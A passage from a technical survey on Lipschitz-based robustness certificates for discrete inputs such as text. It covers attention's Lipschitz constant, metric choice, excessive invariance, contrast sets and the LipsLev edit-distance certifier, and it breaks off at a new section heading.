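Now let the label be the string's parity, meaning whether its number of ones is odd or even. A perfect classifier can score the correct class 1 and the other class 0, which gives every string a margin of 1. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the score for "odd" minus the score for "even" changes from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1. That is a change of 2 at a Hamming distance of 1, so K = 2 and the certified radius is 1/2, which is less than one bit.

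Using different scores would not help. If two neighbouring strings have margins M and M', the difference between the scores changes by M + M' from one string to the other. K must be at least that large, so the radius M/K is always below 1.

The certificate is correct but useless, because it cannot cover a one-bit change when every such change alters the true label. A certified radius of 1 would prove that the classifier gives a string and all its neighbours the same label, and is therefore wrong about the string or about every neighbour. Real identifiers can behave similarly. For example, an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, ends in a check digit, and changing any single digit of a valid ISBN makes it invalid.

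### Replacing tokens with vectors

The usual way around these problems is to work with vectors instead of strings. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In BERT-base, a widely used language model, each embedding has 768 numbers. The rest of the model operates on these vectors, so one can try to bound its Lipschitz constant in the same way as for images.

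Suppose a model's scores have a Lipschitz bound L in embedding space, and a text has a certified radius r there. The certificate then covers replacing one token with any other whose vector is within r of the original. L also gives a bound in terms of Hamming distance, because replacing one token changes the scores by at most L·D if no two token vectors are more than D apart.

A Lipschitz constant measured from the token vectors onwards depends on their scale, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every token vector by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the model's output for every text unchanged, but makes the constant 10 times smaller and the certified radii 10 times larger. The tokens are also 10 times further apart, so the certificates cover the same token replacements. How much robustness a small constant implies therefore depends on the distances between tokens.

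This approach handles insertions and deletions badly. Adding a word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so the old and new sentences differ at almost every position. The new sentence also has more vectors than the old one, so the two lists cannot be subtracted without a rule for padding the shorter one. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies robustness to edits directly, using a distance designed for the purpose.

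### Vectors that correspond to no text

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens occupies 50,000 points in the embedding space, and the rest of the space is empty. The point halfway between the vectors for "good" and "bad", for example, is generally not the vector of any word. Longer texts do not fill the gaps, because all finite strings can be put in a single infinite list, and no list can contain every point of a continuous space. Sun and colleagues conclude that mapping strings into such a space inevitably creates some mismatch.

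A Lipschitz bound on the network covers the empty regions too, which can make it much stricter than necessary. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, each with a single number as its vector, and a sentiment model computes a positive score minus a negative one:

| Token | Vector | Difference between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 1 |
| "fine" | 1 | 0.9 |
| "bad" | 5 | −1 |

Among these three points, the steepest change is from "fine" to "bad", where the difference falls by 1.9 over a distance of 4, so the constant is 0.475. The certified radius at "good" is 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which covers replacing "good" with "fine". But the network is defined for every number, and its output can vary arbitrarily between the tokens. If the difference stays at 0.9 up to an input of 2.9 and drops to −1 by 3.1, the constant over the whole line is at least 9.5. The certified radius at "good" is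 then at most about 0.1, which covers no other token.

The smaller certificate is still correct, because a guarantee over all points includes the points that are texts. It is smaller only because the function is steep in a region that no text can reach. Such a region differs from one that real inputs rarely reach, because an attacker could aim for a rare input but cannot type a vector that belongs to no token.

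Some people can supply such vectors, however. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) studies prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model by placing extra material in front of its input. This material can be learned vectors rather than words. For anyone with this access, the empty regions contain possible inputs, so a guarantee that covers them is not too strict.

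### Why self-attention has no global constant

Even if we accept the extra strictness, we need a finite Lipschitz bound for the network, and self-attention has none when its inputs can be arbitrary vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for every ℓp norm.

Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. To find the weights for one token, it takes the dot product of that token's vector with every vector in the text, multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to 1. Learned matrices adjust the vectors along the way.

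The problem already appears when each vector is a single number. Token i then gives token j a weight proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a learned constant. If xᵢ is 0, all the products are 0, every token gets the same weight, and the output is the plain average. When xᵢ moves away from 0, the weights tilt towards one end of the range. Kim and colleagues show that at xᵢ = 0 the output changes at the rate

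a · (variance of the N numbers) + 1/N.

The variance measures how spread out the numbers are, and it has no upper limit. Take three tokens with the values 0, s and −s, and let a = 1. The rate for the first token is 1 when s = 1, about 67 when s = 10 and about 6,667 when s = 100. At s = 100, moving the first value from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5. The rate keeps growing with s, so no constant can bound it for every s.

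### What a finite vocabulary and a length limit change

The proof requires vectors that can be arbitrarily far apart, but a text model has a finite vocabulary, so the distance between its token vectors is bounded. If the model also accepts only a limited number of tokens, it has finitely many possible inputs, and by the earlier argument every function on them is Lipschitz. Meyer and colleagues also note that the input space is finite in practice and therefore bounded.

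The constant is also finite if we include the empty regions between tokens, as long as we stay within a bounded part of the space. As Kim and colleagues note, a function with continuous derivatives cannot become infinitely steep on a closed and bounded region. The same holds in deeper layers, because an average of bounded vectors is bounded, and so are the outputs of the layers that follow.

Many transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before attention, so the vectors attention receives are limited in size whatever the original ones were. Kim and colleagues show that layer normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant, so for a fixed text length such a transformer is Lipschitz even on arbitrary vectors. Meyer and colleagues' statement that transformers are not globally Lipschitz describes a simplified version without this step. Sun and colleagues'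 claim is therefore right about the attention layer alone, but it is not true of all transformers, and it is not true of any standard transformer on text of limited length.

A finite constant may still be far too large to be useful. Kim and colleagues warn that we can know a function is Lipschitz without knowing anything about its constant. They add that each layer's inputs come from a different region, which depends on the weights of the earlier layers. Computing the exact constant over texts by comparing pairs is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 512 tokens allow about 10^2406 texts.

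Formulas give an idea of the size. Meyer and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues for a single attention head, which is one of several copies of the operation that run side by side in each layer. If the text has n tokens and no token vector is longer than r, the constant is at most

√3 · V · √(A²·r⁴·(4n + 1) + n),

where V and A are the norms of the head's learned matrices: V for the matrix that transforms the vectors before averaging, and A for the product of the two matrices used in the comparison. For long vectors, this grows with the square of r and with the square root of n. The growth with √n is not slack in the proof, since Castin and colleagues showed that it really occurs up to a length that increases exponentially with r².

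A bound by Geshkovski and colleagues, which Meyer and colleagues also quote, does not depend on the length of the text:

V · (1 + 3·A·r²) · e^(2·A·r²).

To compare them, suppose that V = 1 and A = 1/8. Matrices of norm 1 give this value of A in a head with 64 dimensions, because attention divides its dot products by the square root of the dimension, which is 8.

| Longest token vector (r) | First bound, 512 tokens | First bound, 100,000 tokens | Second bound, any length |
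|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 565 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 248 | 3,467 | 5,374 |
| 30 | 8,820 | 123,239 | about 10^100 |

The last row is the realistic one for BERT-base, whose longest vectors have a length of about 30 according to Meyer and colleagues. The value of 8,820 is for one attention head in one layer. Raising it to the 12th power to account for 12 layers gives about 10^47, before counting any other part of the network.

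When a whole token changes, the Lipschitz bound is often weaker than the limit that follows simply from the outputs being bounded. In this example, each output of the head is an average of vectors no longer than 30, so no output can move by more than 60, however the text changes. Over 512 tokens, the total movement is therefore at most 60·√512, or about 1,358. The Lipschitz bound improves on this only if the old and new token vectors are less than 1,358/8,820, or about 0.15, apart.

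### Recent bounds for transformers

Researchers have tried to bring these numbers down in two ways, by analysing ordinary attention more closely and by changing it. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) takes the closer look. Its bound depends on the weights that attention actually assigns to a particular input. In the form given by Luo and colleagues, the constant at an input x is at most

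V · (‖P‖ + 2·‖x‖²·A·m),

where P is the table of attention weights and m measures how easily the weights in any one row can shift. If each token puts all its weight on one other token, m is 0 and the term that grows with the input vanishes. If a token spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, that row contributes only 1/n. The worst case is an even split between two tokens, where m reaches its maximum of 1/2 and a small change can tip the balance.

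The bound's value at one input indicates where attention is fragile, but a certificate requires the largest value over the whole surrounding region, because the attention weights may be less favourable a short distance away. The bound also covers separate attention blocks, not a complete model.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds a complete transformer, layer by layer. Where the transformer sums the outputs of two operations, the calculation adds their constants instead of multiplying them. The bound for attention is the larger of 1 and the product ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), where q and k are the vectors that attention compares and v are the ones it averages. This bound is 1 if all the vectors have norm 1 but 100 if they all have norm 10, so controlling their size is as important as controlling the weights.

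Changing the attention formula can remove the dependence on vector size. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between two vectors, and used the same matrix for both sides of the comparison. They proved that the result is Lipschitz on all inputs. For 512 tokens and one 64-dimensional head with matrices of norm 1, their ℓ2 bound is about 47, however long the vectors are. This is much lower than 8,820, but the bound still grows slightly faster than √n, and multiplying it across 12 layers gives about 10^20.

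The change had little effect on performance in experiments that trained small transformers to predict the next character of English text. The best test loss (lower is better) was 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.008 for the new kind. A stricter version, which divides the output of attention by the bound so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, reached 1.029 but needed 16 layers, compared with 8 for ordinary attention. These models were tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

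*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) removes the Lipschitz constant's growth with length for part of the input. It distinguishes the query, the token whose output the model is computing, from the context, the rest of the text. Its architecture has a constant of 1 with respect to the query for any fixed context, however long. With respect to the context, the paper establishes only that the constant is finite. Someone attacking a text classifier can usually alter any word, including words in the context, where the constant of 1 does not apply.

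Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, set attackers aside and ask about harmless variations such as typos and changes of formatting. They model such a variation as a random vector added to the numbers inside the model. Suppose that it changes each of n numbers by at most c, independently of the others, and that some output of the model has a Lipschitz constant of γ. With probability at least 1 − φ, the output then shifts by less than

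C + c·γ·√(2n·ln(2m/φ))

on all m inputs in a given set, where C is the largest average shift for any of them. Under the ℓ2 norm, this is weaker than the plain Lipschitz bound. The added vector has length at most c·√n, so the output can never shift by more than γ·c·√n, and the second term of the formula is always larger than that on its own. They also derive a version that uses the variance of the shift and needs no Lipschitz constant.

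They argue that when C is large, reducing γ is not enough to make a model robust. This overstates the case, because C also depends on γ. If no shift can exceed γ·c·√n, neither can the average shift. Their point does hold if someone lowers γ only by scaling down the outputs, which shrinks the margins equally. They propose estimating the average shift and subtracting it. In tests on three open-weight language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this improved accuracy on altered prompts for some tasks but did not help on others. Independent noise is also a poor model of typos, because a typo replaces whole tokens and so changes hundreds of numbers together, although they extend the theory to cases without independence.

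## Does a small distance between two inputs mean that they should get the same label?

Sun and colleagues use the sentences "I am happy" and "I am sad", which differ by one word, to show that the right distance between two texts depends on the task. If the task is to identify a sentence's structure, both sentences have the same label, so a robust model's output should not change when "sad" replaces "happy". In sentiment classification, the labels are opposite, so, as with parity, a classifier that labels both sentences correctly cannot have a certified radius of one word at either.

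No single distance on text works for every task, so someone has to choose one for each task. A distance suited to sentiment would have to put the two sentences far apart, and a structure classifier would then get no certificate for a change that it handles well. Any two different texts also have different labels in some task, even if that task is just to tell them apart. A distance that is safe for every task must therefore place every text outside the certified radius of every other, as the discrete metric does, and it then certifies only the input itself.

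### The judge's metric

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017) defines the right distance between two inputs as the one used by the judge, meaning whoever or whatever determines the ground truth. The judge is often a person but can be a machine. In one case the paper describes, researchers altered malicious PDF files until a classifier labelled them benign, but the judge, a virtual machine that ran the files, still identified them as malicious.

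Wang and colleagues describe both the judge and the model as extracting features from the input and then applying a simple rule to them. Each therefore has its own distance between inputs, measured between the features it extracts. Two pictures of a zero that differ only in the background may be at distance 0 for the judge. Such a distance is not strictly a metric on inputs, because it can be zero between different ones. An adversarial example is an input that is close to the original by the judge's distance and has the same true label, but the model labels it differently.

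They prove when a model has no such examples. Assume that the model almost always gives the same label to inputs that are close by its own distance. It is then robust if and only if

d_judge(x, x') < δ₂ implies d_model(x, x') < δ₁ for all inputs x and x',

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the thresholds for "close". A single unnecessary feature can break this condition. Suppose the true label is the sign of a number a, but the model uses the sign of a + b/2 because b happened to match a in the training data. At a = 1 and b = 1, the model's score is 1.5. Changing b to −3 moves the input no distance at all for the judge, but it lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the label.

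The implication runs in one direction only, so the condition prevents a model from reacting to irrelevant changes but does not require it to react to relevant ones. A model that lacks features the judge needs can satisfy the condition and still be inaccurate, and a model that gives every input the same label satisfies it perfectly.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of norm does not matter if the model and the judge use the same features. This is true only in the sense that some positive radius exists under every norm. The size of that radius can differ greatly between norms, as the conversion of ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ showed.

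People can rarely write down the judge's distance, and most studies use a norm in its place. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding a perfect replacement is as hard as solving the task. The paper calls a distance aligned with the judge if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, one could give every new input the label of the nearest example. This classifier would never make a mistake, so anyone who had the distance could solve the task.

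A certificate can be sound without alignment, however. A certificate of radius r is sound if no input within r of the original has a different true label. This can hold even if a chihuahua is closer to a cat than to a Great Dane. The proof rules out a perfect distance, but an imperfect one may still be reliable over short ranges.

### When nobody knows the right metric in advance

In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) study what happens if the right metric is uncertain during training. They use weighted Hamming distances, which add up a separate weight for each changed position. Such a distance could express the difference between Sun and colleagues' two tasks by giving the position of "happy" a high weight in sentiment classification and a low one in structure identification. The changed positions must have a total weight of less than 1, so the attacker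 cannot change a position with a weight of 1.

In a simplified version of the problem, each input consists of three copies of its label, each encrypted with a different key. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one. The metric protects two of the copies and assigns a distance of 1/3 to changing the third. If the developers know the metric, they store the key to a protected copy, and the model always decrypts the right label. If the attacker can choose the metric after training, they pick one that exposes the copy whose key the model has, and replace that copy with an encryption of the opposite label. The model cannot read the other two copies, so it outputs the wrong label. A model with all three keys could decrypt every copy and take a majority vote, which would be correct under any of these metrics.

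In the full version, a model of size ℓ is enough when the metric is known, and a model of size n·ℓ is enough for every metric in the class, where n is a parameter of the problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an efficient attacker who chooses the metric can fool every efficient model smaller than n·ℓ/2. For n = 10,000, not knowing the metric therefore requires a model at least 5,000 times larger.

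The problem is contrived, and the theorem does not show that sentiment classification or any other real task behaves this way. But the uncertainty is realistic. Döttling and colleagues point out that a person may not notice a few changed pixels, a small shift or a slight rotation, and that no single metric captures all of these. Developers of a language model that handles many tasks face a similar uncertainty, since they do not know which task a user will give it.

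### Two kinds of error

A wrong metric can cause two kinds of error. Suppose we classify sentiment and measure distance in word edits. "I am sad" is one edit from "I am happy" and has the opposite label, while "I am really very happy" is two edits away and has the same label. No certified radius around "I am happy" avoids both errors. A radius of zero edits leaves the longer sentence unprotected, so the model may react to words that do not matter. A radius of one edit guarantees that a model that labels "I am happy" correctly will get "I am sad" wrong.

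Tramèr and colleagues make this argument for any distance that is not aligned with the judge. They call the errors excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity by changing the model's label without changing the true label. An attacker exploits excessive invariance by changing the true label while the model's label stays the same.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how far this invariance can go. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into as many numbers as the image contains, 1,000 of which are the class scores. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000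 scores as the first. The network classified about as well as a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152. The changes were not limited in size, so they do not contradict any certificate.

A classifier that ignores part of its input can make both kinds of error. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used a classifier to tell which of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point came from. The classifier ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates but still got nearly every test point right. If an attacker takes a point on the inner sphere and increases only the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, the true label changes but the classifier's label does not. If the attacker takes a point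 on the outer sphere and keeps it there while increasing the ignored coordinates and shrinking the others enough, the classifier's label changes even though the true label is the same.

### Images whose true label changes inside the certified radius

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the true label can change within the radii that researchers use for MNIST digits. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test image towards that digit. In one version, it tried to minimize the number of changed pixels, which is the Hamming distance, often written ℓ0. In another, it could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One member of the team also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor.

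Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| As few pixels as possible (successful changes averaged 26 of 784) | algorithm | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel (ℓ∞) | algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel (ℓ∞) | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel (ℓ∞) | algorithm | 37% |
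| 0.4 per pixel (ℓ∞) | hand | 88% |

They tested the 0.4 images on a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. On the 100 images made by the algorithm, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificates. But it agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% of those images, and on only 12% of the images made by hand. The proof behind the certificates is correct, but it shows only that the model's label does not change, and for many of these images the label should have changed.

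Defences made this problem worse. On images altered by 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a robust model, did so only 8% of the time, although its accuracy under ordinary attacks of the same size was 60%. These percentages are based on a few dozen images at most, but every robust model did worse than the undefended one. Training with rotated and shifted digits helped, but it did not close the gap for models trained against large changes.

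Yang and colleagues found wide ℓ∞ gaps between the classes of MNIST, but only for images in the dataset, where the digits are centred and straightened. People can still label the altered digits, which are not in the dataset. Wide gaps between the classes in a dataset therefore do not show that a certificate of half the width of those gaps is safe.

A smaller radius makes the certificates sound again but leaves more harmless changes uncovered. Tramèr and colleagues also report that even models trained against ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to their altered digits than undefended models. Training for invariance within a small radius seems to have made the models more invariant outside it too.

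### Small edits that change the label of a text

For text, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents test cases in which a small edit usually changes the correct label. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. Changing "worn" to "banned" in a claim about school uniforms turns an argument against the claim into one for it. Other edits were longer, especially in film reviews. The test cases are based on ten existing datasets, and for most of these, the people who built the dataset also wrote the edits.

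A contrast set is a group of such edited inputs, all close to one original. Its formal definition requires a distance, but Gardner and colleagues found it more useful to let experts judge what counted as similar. The experts did not look for the weaknesses of a particular model. The scores below are percentages on each dataset's own measure. "All correct" is the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right.

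| Task | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, all correct | Humans, original | Humans, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Working out what words refer to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Applying a paragraph to a new situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
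| Reading with counting and arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Attaching phrases in English sentences | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |

Human scores fell much less than the models' scores, so the edited questions were not simply harder or badly written. The last row is a clear case of excessive invariance. The parser had to decide, for instance, whether "with" belongs to the verb, as in eating spaghetti with forks, or to the noun, as in spaghetti with meatballs. It usually made the same choice whatever followed "with", although the same kind of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test.

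All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current language models would perform. The pairs still show that a one-word edit can change the correct answer in many tasks. But Gardner and colleagues chose edits that would change the label, so their data cannot show how common such edits are.

### How many parts of a text can change its label

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measured this for 15 language tasks. They score labels from −1 to 1. To test a block of words, they replace it with alternatives plausible in context and calculate the variance of the label. The variance is 0 if the label never changes and 1 if the label is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. The text's block sensitivity is the largest sum of variances they can get by dividing the text into separate blocks.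 For the parity of n random bits, block sensitivity is n, the highest possible value.

Two film reviews show the difference context makes. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", ten plausible replacements for "gorgeous" were all positive, so the variance was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included "bleak" and "small", and the variance was 0.58. The first review had a block sensitivity of 0.93, and the second had a block sensitivity of 1.88.

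For each task, Hahn and colleagues took at least 150 examples, used one language model to propose replacements, and used another model to label the results. Simple text classification tasks, including sentiment analysis, mostly had block sensitivities below 3. Three tasks designed to require reasoning had the highest averages. One of these was RTE, in which a model decides whether one text implies another. In one RTE example, the claim that Steve Jobs worked for Apple followed from a passage about his resignation. The models found five separate places where an edit could break the implication. One such edit changed "Apple" to "Google" in the claim.

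These estimates could have reflected the models' own fragility, so Hahn and colleagues repeated part of the work with human labels. The human and model estimates correlated at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for RTE, and RTE remained the more sensitive task. In another experiment, 30 people looked for separate places where they could flip the label, and they also found more in RTE. However, the measure counts large edits as well as small ones, since a block can contain eight or more words. The estimates are also somewhat too low because the search covered only some of the possible blocks.

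Hahn and colleagues link sensitivity directly to the Lipschitz constant for one family of classifiers. These compute features from k neighbouring words at a time, average them over the text, and apply a function with Lipschitz constant L to the average. If no feature vector is longer than C, the block sensitivity is at most

2·L²·C²·k².

A classifier of this kind that matches the correct labels on a text with block sensitivity B therefore needs an L of at least √(B/2)/(C·k). With single-word features of length at most 1, this means at least 1 for B = 2 and at least 2 for B = 8. The bound does not cover transformers in general, but it shows that a task can require a larger constant.

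### Is text different in kind from images?

One reply to Sun and colleagues is that images have the same problem in a milder form. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch easy to recognise. Any ℓ2 radius large enough to include the noisy image also includes the pineapple image. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a pattern of ℓ∞ size 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

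These changes are much larger than current certificates cover. The largest certified radius in the LipNeXt results for ImageNet is 1, about a nineteenth of the distance to the pineapple. Most photographs thus have a range of small radii within which the true label probably does not change. A sentence such as "I am happy" has no such range in sentiment classification, because the smallest possible replacement is a whole word, which is enough to reverse the meaning.

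The reply is still largely right, because the difference depends more on the task than on the type of input. The first film review in Hahn and colleagues' example can keep its label through many word replacements, while labeling images by whether they have an odd number of bright pixels would be as fragile as parity. The problem is common in text because many ordinary language tasks depend on single words.

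### Choosing a metric for fairness

The question of who should choose the metric also arises in research on fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2011) proposes that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, and expresses this as a Lipschitz condition. The classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, and a metric gives the distance between any two people on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people's probabilities of an outcome must not differ by more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

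The definition takes the metric as given, but whoever sets the metric influences how groups fare. Dwork and colleagues show that their condition guarantees similar outcomes for two groups as a whole only if the groups are close under the metric. They measure this closeness with the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that one group's members would have to move to match the other's.

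*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) assigns the choice to the people who set the policy, and warns that it is difficult because people who are similar for one purpose may not be for another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal by Ilvento to consult a human arbiter. The arbiter's task is harder than judging altered digits, where forty people could mostly agree on what an image showed. Whether two applicants deserve the same chance of a loan is a moral question, and reasonable arbiters may disagree. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a sample of judgements, even from a trusted arbiter, cannot guarantee the condition for every pair of people.

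## Where have Lipschitz-type guarantees worked on discrete inputs?

A useful certificate for strings needs a Lipschitz constant small enough for the guarantee to cover at least one edit, and a task in which nearby strings usually share a label. Researchers have found such combinations for some text classifiers, malware detectors, databases and ordinary programs.

### A radius counted in edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, which limits how much a text classifier's scores can change per character edit. The classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the character, and uses a table to convert it to a learned vector of 150 numbers. A convolutional layer then slides a window of 5 or 10 characters along the text and computes 100 numbers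 at each position. After a ReLU, the model adds up the results over all positions, and a linear layer turns the totals into scores.

To multiply the layers' constants, we need a distance between the outputs of each layer, but edit distance compares only characters. LipsLev uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng introduced in 2004. To compare two lists of vectors, we can insert zero vectors anywhere in either list until both have the same length, then add up the distances between vectors in matching positions. The ERP distance is the smallest total we can get this way. For one-hot vectors under the ℓ∞ norm, each substitution, insertion or deletion adds exactly 1 to the total, so the ERP distance equals the edit distance. ERP is not strictly a metric, because a list and the same list with a zero vector added are different but have distance 0.

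Each step of the classifier then has its own constant:

| Step | Constant |
|---|---|
| Characters to vectors | the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater |
| Convolution with a window of q characters | ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where each K is the matrix for one place in the window |
| ReLU | 1 |
| Adding up over positions | 1 |
| Final scores | the norm of the difference between two classes' weights |

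The product of these constants, G, is meant to bound how much one edit can change the margin. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by its constant, which keeps G at or below 1. A text with a margin of 2.7 then has a certified radius of at least two edits. Computing the radius takes one forward pass.

This step is necessary but lowers accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the same network with ordinary training reached 87.2% accuracy on held-out sentences, but its G was about 129, too large to certify any sentence against even one edit. With G held at 1, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and 7.2% of the sentences were certified against one edit. Giving every sentence the same label would have scored 55.7%.

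### A gap in the proof

The constant for the convolution is correct for substitutions. Replacing one character changes the q windows that contain it, and the change enters each window through a different matrix. An insertion also separates characters that used to share a window, which the proof does not account for.

The problem appears in a small example with the 40-character text "abab…ab", where 0.5 represents "a" and −0.5 represents "b". A single filter subtracts the first value in each ten-character window from the last. The formula gives a constant of 2, but inserting one more "b" in the middle lowers the sum of the filter's positive outputs by 4, from 20 to 16. For a model with one convolutional layer, multiplying the constant by the window's width makes it a valid bound, but divides the radii by up to 10.

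The published results for one edit are still credible, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran an exhaustive check. They tested their classifiers on every text within one edit of each original, up to 85,686 variants for a single news item. In every setting, the share of texts they certified was smaller than the share that passed this check. An exhaustive check for two edits would have taken too long, so they compared those certificates with an attack called Charmer. The table gives the results for the norm that certified the most texts at one edit. The figures come from up to 1,000 texts per dataset, except for Fake-News, which has 50.

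| Dataset | Accuracy, unaltered | Correct after every possible single edit | Certified, 1 edit | Correct under attack, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits | Time per text, exhaustive check | Time per text, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% | 29 s | 0.010 s |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% | 2.3 s | 0.002 s |
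| Fake-News (news articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% | 979 s | 0.014 s |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% | 130 s | 0.005 s |

LipsLev's speed is impressive, but its accuracy is less so, except on Fake-News, where it certifies almost every text that passes the exhaustive check. In a larger test on 1,000 Fake-News articles, it certified 24.1% for five edits and 4.3% for ten. Because of the gap in the proof, the figures for two or more edits are reliable only for substitutions.

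LipsLev covers only convolutional classifiers, which excludes essentially all modern language models. Each extra convolutional layer (up to four) lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy. Transformers raise the problem of attention's Lipschitz constant, and most also use a tokenizer to split text into tokens. Luo and colleagues note that the ERP distance also works on tokens if each has its own one-hot vector. But the radius then counts token edits, and a single typo can split one token into several. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that handling typos would require a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer.

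### Bounds for turning text into vectors

Any robustness bound for a model that works on vectors also gives a bound for text if we know how far an edit to the text can move the vectors. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau, 2023) derives this for several standard ways of converting text to vectors, measuring the size of an edit by Hamming distance, counted in tokens.

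The simplest conversion joins the token vectors end to end. If no two token vectors are more than D apart, replacing k tokens moves the result by at most

D·√k.

A bound that grows with √k instead of k is called a Hölder bound. For strings, it is stronger than a Lipschitz bound with the same constant, because k is a whole number and √k is never larger than k. For example, replacing four tokens moves the input by at most 2D, whereas adding up the four changes would give a bound of 4D.

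TF-IDF, an older method, ignores word order. It gives each word in the dictionary a number, which is the word's share of the document multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. Catellier and colleagues prove that replacing k words in a document of T words moves this vector by at most

4·m·v·k/T,

where v is the largest weight and m is how often the document's most frequent word occurs. They point out that m can be as large as T, in which case the bound no longer shrinks with length.

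Counting the changes directly avoids this problem. Replacing one word lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the vector moves by at most √2·v/T, and k replacements move it by at most √2·v·k/T. For a document of T = 500 words with v = 9, m = 20 and k = 5, Catellier and colleagues' bound is 7.2 and the direct bound is about 0.13.

People usually rescale TF-IDF vectors to length 1. Catellier and colleagues' bound for the rescaled vectors grows with √(k/T), as long as the number of replacements is limited. When they replaced random words in IMDB film reviews, the largest changes followed this pattern. They also prove a Lipschitz bound for doc2vec, which learns a vector for a whole document.

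A classifier with a small Lipschitz constant over TF-IDF features gets stronger robustness certificates as the text gets longer. This is useful for identifying the topic of a long article, but bad for a long contract in which one word reverses an obligation, because one word can hardly change the classifier's output. Catellier and colleagues acknowledge that changing a word is usually not harmless.

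### Voting over random deletions

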